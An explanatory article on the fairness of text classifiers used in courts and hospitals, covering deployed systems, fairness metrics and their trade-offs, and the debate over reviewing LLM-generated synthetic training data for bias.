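# Fairness of text classifiers in legal and medical decisions, and the bias review of synthetic training data

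## Text classifiers in courts and clinics, and how fairness is measured

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed set, such as "violation found" or "high risk of readmission". Courts use these models to sort incoming cases, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may need attention. Researchers have built many more, including models that predict rulings or extract facts from clinical notes. All of them make mistakes, and their mistakes can affect some groups more than others. Researchers who study fairness try to detect, explain and reduce these differences.

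Developers now train many classifiers partly on synthetic data, meaning examples that a model wrote or rewrote instead of examples from real records. The model that produces them, called the generator, is usually a large language model (LLM), trained on very large amounts of text to write, rewrite or label text on instruction. Synthetic examples may fill gaps in the real records, for instance where a hospital has few notes about patients from a small minority. They may also pass the generator's social bias on to the classifier. Finding out which has happened requires measuring the classifier's fairness, and the standard measures can disagree for purely arithmetic reasons.

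### From text to label

The European Court of Human Rights decides complaints that a state has violated someone's human rights. A common research task is to predict, from the facts of a case alone, which articles of the human rights convention the court found the state had breached. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, used 11,000 such cases from the fairness benchmark FairLex, with ten possible labels, one per article. They trained their models on 9,000 cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on 1,000 cases from 2017 to 2019.

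Case files are too long for a small language model to process at once, so the classifier converts each paragraph separately into a list of numbers. A second network adjusts each list based on the others and merges them into a single list for the whole case. A last layer converts that list into a score for each article, and the classifier applies the label "violation" to articles that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an article that scores 0.62 gets the label and one that scores 0.41 does not. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the court's actual decisions and adjusts the network's weights to bring the scores closer to those decisions.

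The medical counterpart uses a discharge note, the summary a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital, to estimate the chance that the patient will be back within 30 days. A hospital might have a nurse telephone every patient who scores above 0.25. The mathematics does not determine this threshold. A lower one would catch more of the patients who will return but lead to more unnecessary calls to those who won't, so the hospital's choice depends on how many nurses it employs and how bad its managers think a missed patient is.

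Violation labels record judgments, while readmission labels record events, although one hospital's records may miss a return to another hospital. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury warn that labels based on judgments carry the subjective reading of particular judges, especially in hard cases. A classifier that reproduced the violation labels perfectly would have learned to predict a court's decisions, but not necessarily to identify who was wronged.

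### Systems in real use

The systems whose daily use is well documented do simpler work than predicting judgments. At the Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart, an assistant called OLGA sorts appeals from car buyers in the diesel emissions scandal. In *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal*, Spoenle (2026) describes how the software goes through the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply, extracts details such as the engine type and whether the maker recalled the car, and assigns each appeal to a category. The judges defined both the details and the categories, and they can see where in the file each detail came from. If the documents give contradictory results, a judge sorts the case by hand. Of more than 28,000 diesel appeals, fewer than 5,000 remained in autumn 2025. This decline cannot be attributed to the software alone, since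 Germany's Federal Court of Justice clarified the law on damages in June 2023.

The deployed system most similar to the readmission task is a classifier at a University of Wisconsin hospital that searches clinical notes for signs of opioid use disorder. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) evaluates its first eight months of hospital-wide use in 2023. Software converts each note into standard medical concepts, drawn from a vocabulary of 37,317, and a neural network turns the concepts into a probability. The system recalculates the probability whenever staff add a note. If it exceeds 0.05, the next clinician to open the patient's chart sees an alert recommending a consultation with an addiction specialist. One emergency note about a man with abdominal pain, which listed a past heroin overdose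 among old fractures and asthma, scored 0.675.

The screener flagged 157 of roughly 17,600 hospital stays, or 0.9%. The team had expected about 3% of inpatients to have the disorder, so either it was rarer than they thought or the screener missed many people who had it. The alerts fired 4,328 times in those 157 stays. Clinicians dismissed about nine in ten alerts without giving a reason, and an alert led directly to a consultation in 34 of the stays. Staff could treat patients unequally when deciding which alerts to act on, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

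Brazil's Supreme Federal Court developed a third system, Victor, to help sort the constitutional appeals it receives. Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas explain in *An Analysis of the Normative and Constitutional Adequacy of the Victor Project* that Victor focuses on "general repercussion", the court's filter for cases whose importance extends beyond the parties.

Spoenle mentions two other German tools, FraUKe and MAKI, as efforts to speed up air passengers' claims. The official status list in the *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026) of the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, describes OLGA as live at Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, MAKI as still in development and testing, and FraUKe as a demonstrator whose project has ended. The violation-prediction models of T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury were also experiments rather than working systems.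 They ran on closed cases, so their predictions could not affect any applicant.

### Scarce labels and synthetic text

Raw text is plentiful, but developers lack labelled text that they can lawfully use. By 2017 more than 95% of US hospitals had adopted electronic records and more than 80% were collecting clinical notes electronically, according to *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (2023).

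Privacy accounts for much of the shortage. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024) searched the literature for studies that had tested the fairness of a language-processing tool on patient data. They found 24, all using data from American hospitals. Most of the publicly available free-text data came from MIMIC, a collection of US hospital records, or its offshoots. Hospitals usually remove identifying details from notes before sharing them, and the sensitive details they most want to remove are often the ones a fairness audit needs. Courts face a similar problem, and the German status list contains four tools for anonymising court decisions.

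Labels are also expensive, because the people competent to assign them are doctors and lawyers. Some labels are already on record, such as the outcome stated in a judgment, but others require someone to question the patient or read the whole file. The Wisconsin screener was trained on the results of a drug-use questionnaire covering more than 35,000 hospital stays, and Afshar and colleagues consider such manual screening too demanding to extend to every inpatient.

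Data on small groups is even scarcer when the condition is rare. If 3% of inpatients have opioid use disorder, 10,000 labelled stays contain about 300 positive cases. Black patients made up 5.8% of the Wisconsin hospital's inpatients, so at an equal rate of illness about 17 of the 300 cases would involve Black patients. That is too few for a classifier to learn much about the group or for an auditor to measure much.

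Anadria and colleagues name synthetic data as one possible remedy. Developers mostly use it for data augmentation, which means adding altered or synthetic examples to a real training set. The term covers several practices, and for bias it matters which part of an example the generator supplied.

The most thoroughly synthetic kind is text that an LLM writes from a prompt. For example, a developer asks for the discharge note of a 70-year-old woman with heart failure who returned to hospital within a month. The prompt fixes the label and a few facts, and the LLM fills in everything else, including her job, her living situation, and whether the note describes her as cooperative. Any stereotype the LLM has learned can influence those details.

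In rephrasing, an LLM rewords a real judgment or note, and the developer keeps the original label, assuming that the meaning has not changed. The rephrased texts keep the mix of cases in the real records, including any imbalance, but their wording shifts toward the LLM's typical phrasing.

To stop the classifier from linking a group to the outcome, a developer may also make group-swapped copies, in which "Mr" becomes "Ms" or one name replaces another while the label stays the same. This is harder with medical text because sex is part of the clinical content. Anadria and colleagues describe a related attempt to delete the most gendered words from clinical notes, which removed "he" and "she" but also "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis". A careless swap has the opposite problem of changing too little, so a man's note may become one about a woman with a prostate.

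Finally, an LLM can label real text, such as clinical notes. If the LLM tends to judge similar patients differently, its labels will reflect that tendency, and the classifier will learn to reproduce it.

### Counting errors by group

Most fairness measures begin with a count of right and wrong answers in each group. For example, a classifier might read texts about two groups of 1,000 people each and flag those it predicts will return to hospital. In group A 400 people return, and in group B 200 do, so the base rate (the share of the group who return) is 40% for A and 20% for B. In each group, the classifier flags 80% of the people who return, and 80% of its flags are correct.

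| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): correct flags | | 320 | 160 |
| False positives (FP): wrong flags | | 80 | 40 |
| False negatives (FN): missed people | | 80 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN): correctly unflagged | | 520 | 760 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
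| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 80/600 = 13.3% | 40/800 = 5% |

A doctor deciding whether to believe a flag cares about the positive predictive value. Someone who has the property cares about the true positive rate, and someone who does not have it cares about the false positive rate. People without the property are 2.7 times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The selection rate counts correct and incorrect flags alike. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and the statistical parity difference here is 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points. Researchers also use this name for differences between other pairs of proportions, so a reported value means little unless they say which two they subtracted. Equal selection rates make sense for some decisions, such as hiring, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*,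 finds them hard to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most medical uses seem similar, since heart failure flags should not be equally common among 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The gap in false positive rates does not require any prejudice in the model. Equal predictive value means that in both groups there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Group A has twice as many people to find, so it collects twice as many right flags and twice as many wrong ones. Those 80 wrong flags land on 600 people, while group B's 40 land on 800. Chouldechova captures the relation in one equation, where p is the base rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of people with the property whom the classifier misses:

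FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This gives a false positive rate of 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.133 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ when the base rates do.

A developer can equalize the two groups' false positive rates, but another measure then becomes unequal. If the developer lowered group A's false positive rate to 5% and kept 80% of its flags correct, the classifier would find only 30% of the people with the property in group A, compared with 80% in group B. The developer could instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 13.3% and keep finding 80% of positives in both groups. Then only 60% of group B's flags would be correct, and a doctor would have good reason to take them less seriously.

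Chouldechova worked this out to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is not a text classifier, but the equation uses only counts, so it applies to any classifier. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive value and the rate of missed reoffenders were equal for both groups, that difference would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a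 smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

Moving the cutoff does not help, since the equation holds at every cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the property, and likewise for other scores. The other two are balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the property, and also among people who don't. No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

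Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who have the property, and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, both equations can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the property then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

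Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem holds wherever the scores come from, so it applies to a human judge who estimates risks as much as to software.

These results assume that the labels are correct, which they may not be. "Reoffending", for instance, usually means a new arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. The results also leave open how much inequality is tolerable and on which measure, so they should not be read as an excuse for unfairness.

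The consequences of a flag are the best guide to which measure matters, so a court tool and a hospital tool with identical tables of errors can deserve different verdicts. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which a high-risk rating brings a longer penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between two groups in expected extra penalty is then the added length multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months in the example above, such people in group A would serve one month more on average than those in group B. In a hospital, a flag usually brings help, so the people harmed are those the classifier misses. The true positive rate then matters most, and in the example it is equal for both groups.

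### One number for many groups

Two groups and one label make for a readable table. Ten labels and seven regions do not, and researchers then want a summary. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, found that equal model performance between groups dominates the clinical work on fairness, and T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury start from the same idea in law. Their performance measure is macro-F1. The F1 score of a single label combines two of the rates above, 2 × PPV × TPR / (PPV + TPR), and macro-F1 averages it over all labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. Group disparity (GD) is the spread of that figure across groups:

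GD = √[ (1/n) × Σ (F_g − F̄)² ]

Here F_g is the macro-F1 of group g, F̄ is the average over the groups, and n is the number of groups. A value of zero means the classifier does equally well for every group.

The formula squares the differences, so it loses their direction. Three groups that score 50, 50 and 41 have a disparity of 4.2, and so do three groups that score 50, 41 and 41, although one group trails in the first case and one group leads in the second. A small disparity can also hide a large gap in a particular error. In the worked example, with "flagged" and "not flagged" as the two labels, macro-F1 is 83.3 for group A and 87.5 for group B. The disparity is only 2.1, although the false positive rates differ by a factor of 2.7. Anyone who reports this measure should also report each group's score and error rates.

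### Confidence and abstention

Users can also use a classifier's score to judge how far to trust its label. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Authors define calibration somewhat differently. Chouldechova requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. A score of 0.6 meets her definition if 40% of the people who receive it reoffend in each group. It fails the definition used by Kleinberg and colleagues, which also requires the rate to match the score.

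T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury argue that a classifier can perform equally well for two groups and still be less reliable for one. In their example, it predicts correctly for six of eight men and six of eight women, an accuracy of 75% for both groups. However, its wrong predictions about women have much higher confidence than those about men.

The difference starts to matter when a system may abstain, that is, pass uncertain cases to a person. In the usual set-up, the classifier gives an answer only if its highest probability exceeds a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

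Coverage = cases answered / all cases

Risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose predictions with a confidence below 0.6 go to a human reviewer. The two errors about men have a confidence of 0.55, the two about women have 0.9, and every correct prediction is above 0.6. The reviewer gets both errors about men, and the six remaining predictions about men are all correct. Although the same threshold applies to women, it catches neither error about them, so all eight predictions stand and a quarter of them are wrong.

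To compare classifiers across all thresholds, researchers plot risk against coverage and measure the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. They also use a refinement score, which measures how often a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one; 0 is ideal and 0.5 is no better than chance. The spread formula for group disparity can use either measure in place of macro-F1.

The area can mislead when groups differ in size. For Chinese criminal cases, T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury report an area of about 1,887 for male defendants and 151 for female ones, and conclude that the model's confidence is poorly calibrated for men. Yet macro-F1 (59.1 and 59.6) and refinement (31.4 and 30.0 on a scale to 100) are nearly equal for the two groups. Men account for 92% of the training cases, and the ratio of men to women is close to the roughly 12-to-1 ratio between the areas. If the test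 cases have a similar mix, the larger area for men is more likely due to their greater number of cases than to poor calibration. Refinement does not depend on group size in this way, so it is safer to compare.

### Changing only the group

All the measures so far compare different people. A counterfactual test compares a text with an altered copy of itself. The tester changes only the person's stated or implied group, runs both versions through the classifier, and records whether the output differs. The group may be explicit ("a 54-year-old Black man") or implied through a proxy, meaning a feature such as a name, dialect or postcode that reveals group membership without stating it. The result is a flip rate:

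Flip rate = cases whose label changes / cases tested

If 30 labels change in 1,000 pairs, the flip rate is 3%. Some LLM-based classifiers change a few answers when the same input is run again, so the flip rate is informative only if it exceeds the rate of change between identical runs. The flip rate can also understate an effect. With a threshold of 0.5, changing a name could raise a score from 0.10 to 0.45 without flipping the label, though the person would then be close to being flagged.

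A practical advantage of the test is that it needs no correct labels. It also measures something different from the error rates. A classifier that did not use group membership or any proxy for it would have a flip rate of zero, but it could still produce the false positive rates of 13.3% and 5% in the table, because the base rates differ. Conversely, if a switch from male to female turns 15 labels on and 15 others off, the two versions have identical selection rates, even though 30 people get a different label because of their sex.

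A flipped label is not always an error. Some diseases present differently in men and women, so a classifier may be right to change its label when the patient's sex is changed. In most human rights complaints the applicant's sex should not affect the outcome, but it may be central to a complaint about sex discrimination. Before the test runs, someone who knows the field has to decide which changes should not affect the label.

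## Three views on when bias should be checked

Developers can measure error rates by group and flip rates only after they have trained a classifier. By then, a generator may have added thousands of synthetic examples to the real ones, and training has blended both into the classifier's weights. Some researchers think that is too late and want a bias review, a documented check of the dataset for group-related distortions, before anyone trains a model on it. Others see synthetic data mainly as a remedy, since a developer who controls the generator can produce a fairer dataset than the real records. A third group would put most of the effort into testing the finished system where people use it.

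### Reviewing the data before training

One argument for early review is that bias is easier to fix before training. Suppose an LLM has written 5,000 discharge notes, and its notes about homeless patients often mention missed appointments that weren't in the prompt. Before training, a developer can spot the pattern by comparing these notes with real ones, then delete or rewrite them. After training, the developer can't simply delete the pattern, because it has shaped the classifier's weights along with everything else in the data. An auditor who finds that the classifier overrates the risk of homeless patients can't easily tell whether the real notes, the synthetic notes or the training method caused it. If the developer has shared the dataset, other teams may have the same problem.

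In medicine, *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) calls for audits before training and a record of where each synthetic dataset came from. "Synthetic trust" means unwarranted confidence in a model whose artificial training data look complete and diverse. The paper's example is 1,000 synthetic records generated from ten Native American patients. An analyst who took these for 1,000 separate people and estimated how common a disease was among them would report a margin of error about ten times too small, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people and the data come from only ten.

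A synthetic dataset can also match the real totals but lose the relationships between variables. Obesity and poverty together make diabetes worse, for example, and a generator might reproduce the correct shares of obese and poor patients but lose the link between these factors and the disease. A model trained on its output would then underestimate the risk for people who are both obese and poor. However, Koul and colleagues limit their argument to tables of patient data and exclude text written by LLMs because they think its risks differ substantially. It is reasonable to apply their safeguards to clinical notes, but they do not do so themselves.

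In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) warn against "diversity-washing", in which a developer responds to a valid complaint about an unrepresentative dataset by adding synthetic data that is only superficially diverse. Their example is facial recognition, but the developer of a court tool could face the same criticism for adding a few hundred invented asylum cases and declaring the data balanced.

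The argument becomes more urgent when models learn from other models. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes how one model's mistakes become the next model's ground truth. Suppose a classifier misses a fifth of the true cases in a minority group, and each successor is trained on the previous classifier's labels and misses a fifth of the cases in them. The first classifier's labels include 80% of the true cases, the second's 64% and the third's 51%. Each successor still finds 80% of the cases in the labels it learned from, so a test against those labels would show no decline. The paper also describes another loop, in which people whom a system serves badly stop using it and so disappear from future data.

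Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, argue that such growth can go unnoticed for several rounds if a developer tracks only the usual measures of a language model's quality, because these change later than measures of bias. But bias does not always compound. *Data Feedback Loops* links the degree of amplification to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A model that assigned each label about as often as its training data did would tend to pass on an imbalance without enlarging it.

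Those who favour early review still see a role for synthetic data and later tests. Koul and colleagues accept that carefully chosen synthetic examples can balance a real dataset, and they also want developers to test models for fragility and disclose synthetic origins at deployment. One of their suggested criteria for trust, that sensitivity (the true positive rate) drops by no more than 5% for under-represented groups, can only be checked on a trained model. Wyllie and colleagues go further in using data as a remedy. Under the heading of "algorithmic reparation", they propose choosing training examples so that people who belong to several marginalised groups at once are well represented.

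The position would be much weaker if classifiers trained on synthetic text were at least as fair as those trained on the real text it replaced. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports no significant change in fairness when models predicted hospital deaths and readmissions from rephrased notes. This is weaker evidence about notes that an LLM invents from a prompt, because rephrasing keeps the real patients and their outcomes. The study may also have missed a real difference that was too small for it to detect.

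### Generating better data

Supporters of synthetic data start from the faults of real records. van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, point out that real data may be private, unfair, unbalanced, unrepresentative or missing. A bias review could show that a hospital's notes contain only 17 positive cases from a minority group, but a generator would be needed to create more. The generator can also produce shareable records that belong to no actual patient.

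Tiwald and Ebert, who work for the synthetic-data company MOSTLY AI, want to control bias "at its very source: the training data" (*Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, 2021). They build fairness constraints into the generator so that it produces records with most of the original relationships but without the gender and racial biases. Karri and Mallireddy also address bias when generating data, but for text, using an LLM to rewrite examples so that they refer to a different group (*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, 2025).

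A generator fitted to 300 real cases has no information beyond those 300, so it is not obvious why its examples should help a classifier. Van Breugel and van der Schaar themselves advise some scepticism, but they offer two possible explanations. Real data with many variables may still follow fairly simple patterns, which a generator can learn and use to fill in plausible cases between the known ones. Extra examples, even slightly wrong ones, may also keep a classifier from memorising the quirks of a small dataset. An LLM differs from such a generator because it has been trained on a great deal of text from outside the hospital. It may have learned from that text how heart failure usually presents in a group that the hospital rarely treats, but it may also have learned stereotypes about that group.

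Tiwald and Ebert want algorithms to learn from "the worlds that we strive to live in". That goal suits some tasks better than others. A court that wants to sort appeals without regard to the appellant's nationality can reasonably train on data in which nationality makes no difference. But a hospital might use a classifier to decide which patients get a follow-up call. If poor patients return to hospital more often than others, a classifier trained on records without that difference will miss many of those who return, and they won't get a call.

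Fair data also don't guarantee a fair model. Van Breugel and van der Schaar say that a publisher of fair data can guarantee the fairness of any model trained on them, but they then give a counterexample. In a concrete version of it, two groups are equally large, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and living there strongly predicts the outcome. A publisher copies the real records but fills in the group column at random. Group membership no longer correlates with anything in the copy, so the data look fair. But a classifier trained on the copy learns to flag everyone from the north, which in the real population means 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

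| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Real people | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Randomising the group column left the address intact, and the address is a proxy for the group. Van Breugel and van der Schaar say that a generator which models causes can avoid this problem, but only if the publisher knows where the model will be used, and often the publisher doesn't. They therefore accept the main point made by those who would test the deployed system. They also want measures that show whether a synthetic dataset misrepresents particular groups, which is much of what a bias review is for. They would rather researchers studied the quality of synthetic data than built ever more realistic generators.

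Synthetic data may be hardest to generate for the small groups that most need it, because the generator has few examples to learn from. Privacy protection makes this worse by limiting how much any single record can influence the output. Developers may generate data both to protect privacy and to improve representation, but they may have to give up some of one to get the other.

A fair test of this approach would compare a classifier trained with the added minority examples against one trained on the real data alone, and evaluate both on real people from that group. It should also include a simpler alternative, such as giving the existing minority cases more weight. If the synthetic examples did no better than that, the developer would have taken on the generator's biases without any added benefit.

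### Testing the system in use

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, rejects the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Developers choose a model's size, structure and training method, and some choices do more harm than others. If so, two teams could train on the same reviewed dataset and produce models with different disparities between groups. Hooker sees this as an opportunity because changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

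*Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an essay by a researcher who tested such models, argues that the way a model reads a patient's file affects how its errors are distributed across racial groups. A file consists of sentences within notes and notes within hospital visits. Some models preserve that structure, while others read the file as one continuous stream of text. But the essay also traces bias to what clinicians write down and about whom, which no choice of model can fully repair.

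Settings matter too, so *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) recommends testing each deployed configuration.

Narayanan (2025) goes much further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that fairness belongs to the whole system of decision-making, including the staff, the rules and the chance to appeal, and that an algorithm's statistics are at best loosely related to what happens to people. When courts in Kentucky introduced a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the score was more biased. Neither a review of training data nor a table of the score's error rates would have revealed the difference between judges.

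Narayanan also asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Jailing people for crimes they might commit would still be open to objection. He observes that vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits but, as far as he knows, have not let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. A bias certificate for a dataset could be used in advertising in the same way.

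This argument also counts against some people on Narayanan's side of the debate. A counterfactual test of a deployed model measures only the model, so, like a data review, it would have missed what the Kentucky judges did. Narayanan regards fairness measures as diagnostics that may point to a discriminatory system, and he objects to treating them as constraints to satisfy. He accepts that some cases do involve a biased algorithm that its owner can fix or withdraw, as when Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applications because of gender bias.

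Waiting until deployment to check for bias means people may be harmed before anyone has enough data to notice. If the Wisconsin opioid screener flagged Black patients in proportion to their share of inpatients, it flagged only about nine stays by Black patients in its first eight months, far too few to compare how often its flags were right for Black patients and for others. Testing the finished model on past cases before release avoids some of this delay, but it cannot show how staff will respond to the model.

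Late testing would be less necessary if distortions in a dataset reliably predicted disparities in every kind of model trained on it. Narayanan's broader claim would be in doubt if equalising a classifier's error rates usually equalised what happened to people as well.

### Combining the views

In *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer can do all three things. They wrote for an expert group convened by the PHG Foundation and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. They accept filling gaps in real data as a legitimate reason to use synthetic data. They ask manufacturers to assess the source data, the generator and the output, including whether the synthetic data introduced, preserved or reduced bias, and to monitor real-world performance after release, over the five years until recertification. The document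 is not official guidance and does not cover free text, but the steps it describes do not depend on the data being in tables.

Black et al. (2023) give a reason to combine the steps. They report that fairness work has often had little practical effect, and has sometimes worsened the disparities it was meant to reduce, because researchers applied it at only a few points in building a model.

The views differ mainly on where to spend limited effort and which result should block a release. Reich and colleagues would let the answer depend on risk. They want less reliance on synthetic data for riskier devices, but expect regulators to tolerate some gaps in the evidence if the manufacturer promises to fill them after release.

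Suppose a review finds that synthetic notes call women "anxious" twice as often as real notes do, yet the finished classifier finds 80% of returning patients among both women and men. A strict reviewer would have stopped the project before training, while someone who relied on system tests would release the classifier. Now suppose the notes show no distortion, but the classifier finds 80% of the men who return and only 65% of the women. Here the data review would have let through a system that denies help to women. The example of the northern addresses proves that this can happen, so a clean review cannot justify a release by itself. Whether a bad review should be enough to prevent one is harder to settle, and depends on facts about which the three camps disagree:

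1. Where does bias enter? It could come from the records, the generator, the design of the model or the way staff use its output. Effort spent on the data does little good if most of the harm arises later.
2. Do current systems still treat groups unequally? Audits of older models may not describe newer ones, and a model that treats groups alike in one task may not do so in another.
3. Does synthetic data pass bias on? Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, call this bias inheritance. The answer may differ between rephrased records and invented ones, and between a small synthetic share and a large one.
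4. Can developers correct bias once they find it? If they can do so cheaply in a finished model, early review loses its cost advantage. If each correction reduces one disparity and enlarges another, prevention is worth more.
5. Does a data review predict a model's behaviour? Researchers could train several kinds of classifier on datasets with different measured distortions, then check whether the most distorted data produce the largest disparities. If they do, a bad review would be good grounds for stopping a project before training. Otherwise it would be a reason to test the finished system more closely.

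## How a classifier comes to produce unfair judgments

The value of a data review depends on how much of the unfairness comes from the data. Some is in the labels and the wording of the records before the developer starts. Some also comes from the language model the developer builds the classifier on. The rest arises after training, when someone sets a threshold and staff begin to act on the output.

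### Past decisions as labels

The best-documented case of a biased label comes from an algorithm that did not read text. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm used insurance claims data, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The manufacturer had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more.

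Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively for the median score. But at the score that qualified people automatically for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. A model that predicts spending correctly must therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

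To isolate the label as the cause, the researchers trained new models on the same data in the same way, changing only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

Developers measure accuracy against the labels. If the labels are unfair, a model scores higher when it reproduces the unfairness, and checking calibration or error rates by group against the same labels will not reveal that unfairness.

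In law the label is usually a ruling, and rulings depend partly on who is judging. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. He trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and a general model on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. Part of that gap may come from judges who are easy to predict, since the courts chose the mother in 67.3% of all rulings. But the patterns learned from one judge did not carry over to others, which is harder to explain if every judge applies the law in the same way.

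*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reports that US asylum outcomes also differed between judges and between courts, even after allowing for the applicant's nationality and language. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 58.54% of the variability in decisions to partisanship. A classifier trained on all these rulings learns a blend of the judges' habits. If most applicants of one nationality lived near a strict court, it could learn that people of that nationality tend to lose, and it would still predict that court's rulings well. Adding a fairness constraint during training does not solve this problem. As *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) points out, the model is still trained to predict the observed decision, which may itself be unfair.

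### The wording of the records

Even when the labels are sound, the text can describe similar people differently. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) examined 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians in the Johns Hopkins health system wrote between 2016 and 2023. They trained a classifier to find language that undermined a patient's credibility. Some of this language cast doubt on the patient's sincerity, such as "claims" or "insists", and some on their competence, above all "poor historian", medical shorthand for someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness. They also trained the classifier to find praise, such as "good historian".

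| Language in the note | White patients | Black patients | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubt about credibility | 0.72% | 1.09% | 1.29 |
| Doubt about sincerity | 0.42% | 0.65% | 1.16 |
| Doubt about competence | 0.33% | 0.56% | 1.50 |
| Support for competence | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.82 |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of notes. The paper's own table lists slightly higher figures for the first row, 0.76% and 1.18%. An odds ratio of 1.29 means that the odds of finding such language were 29% higher in a Black patient's notes, after adjusting for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, substance use, severe mental illness, hospital department and the writer's role. Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.55.

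The pattern had exceptions. Notes about Asian patients contained less doubt than those about White patients, and terms for drug-seeking appeared less often in Black patients' notes. The researchers suspect that clinicians avoid those terms because they know the stereotype. The study cannot show whether the doubt in any particular note was justified.

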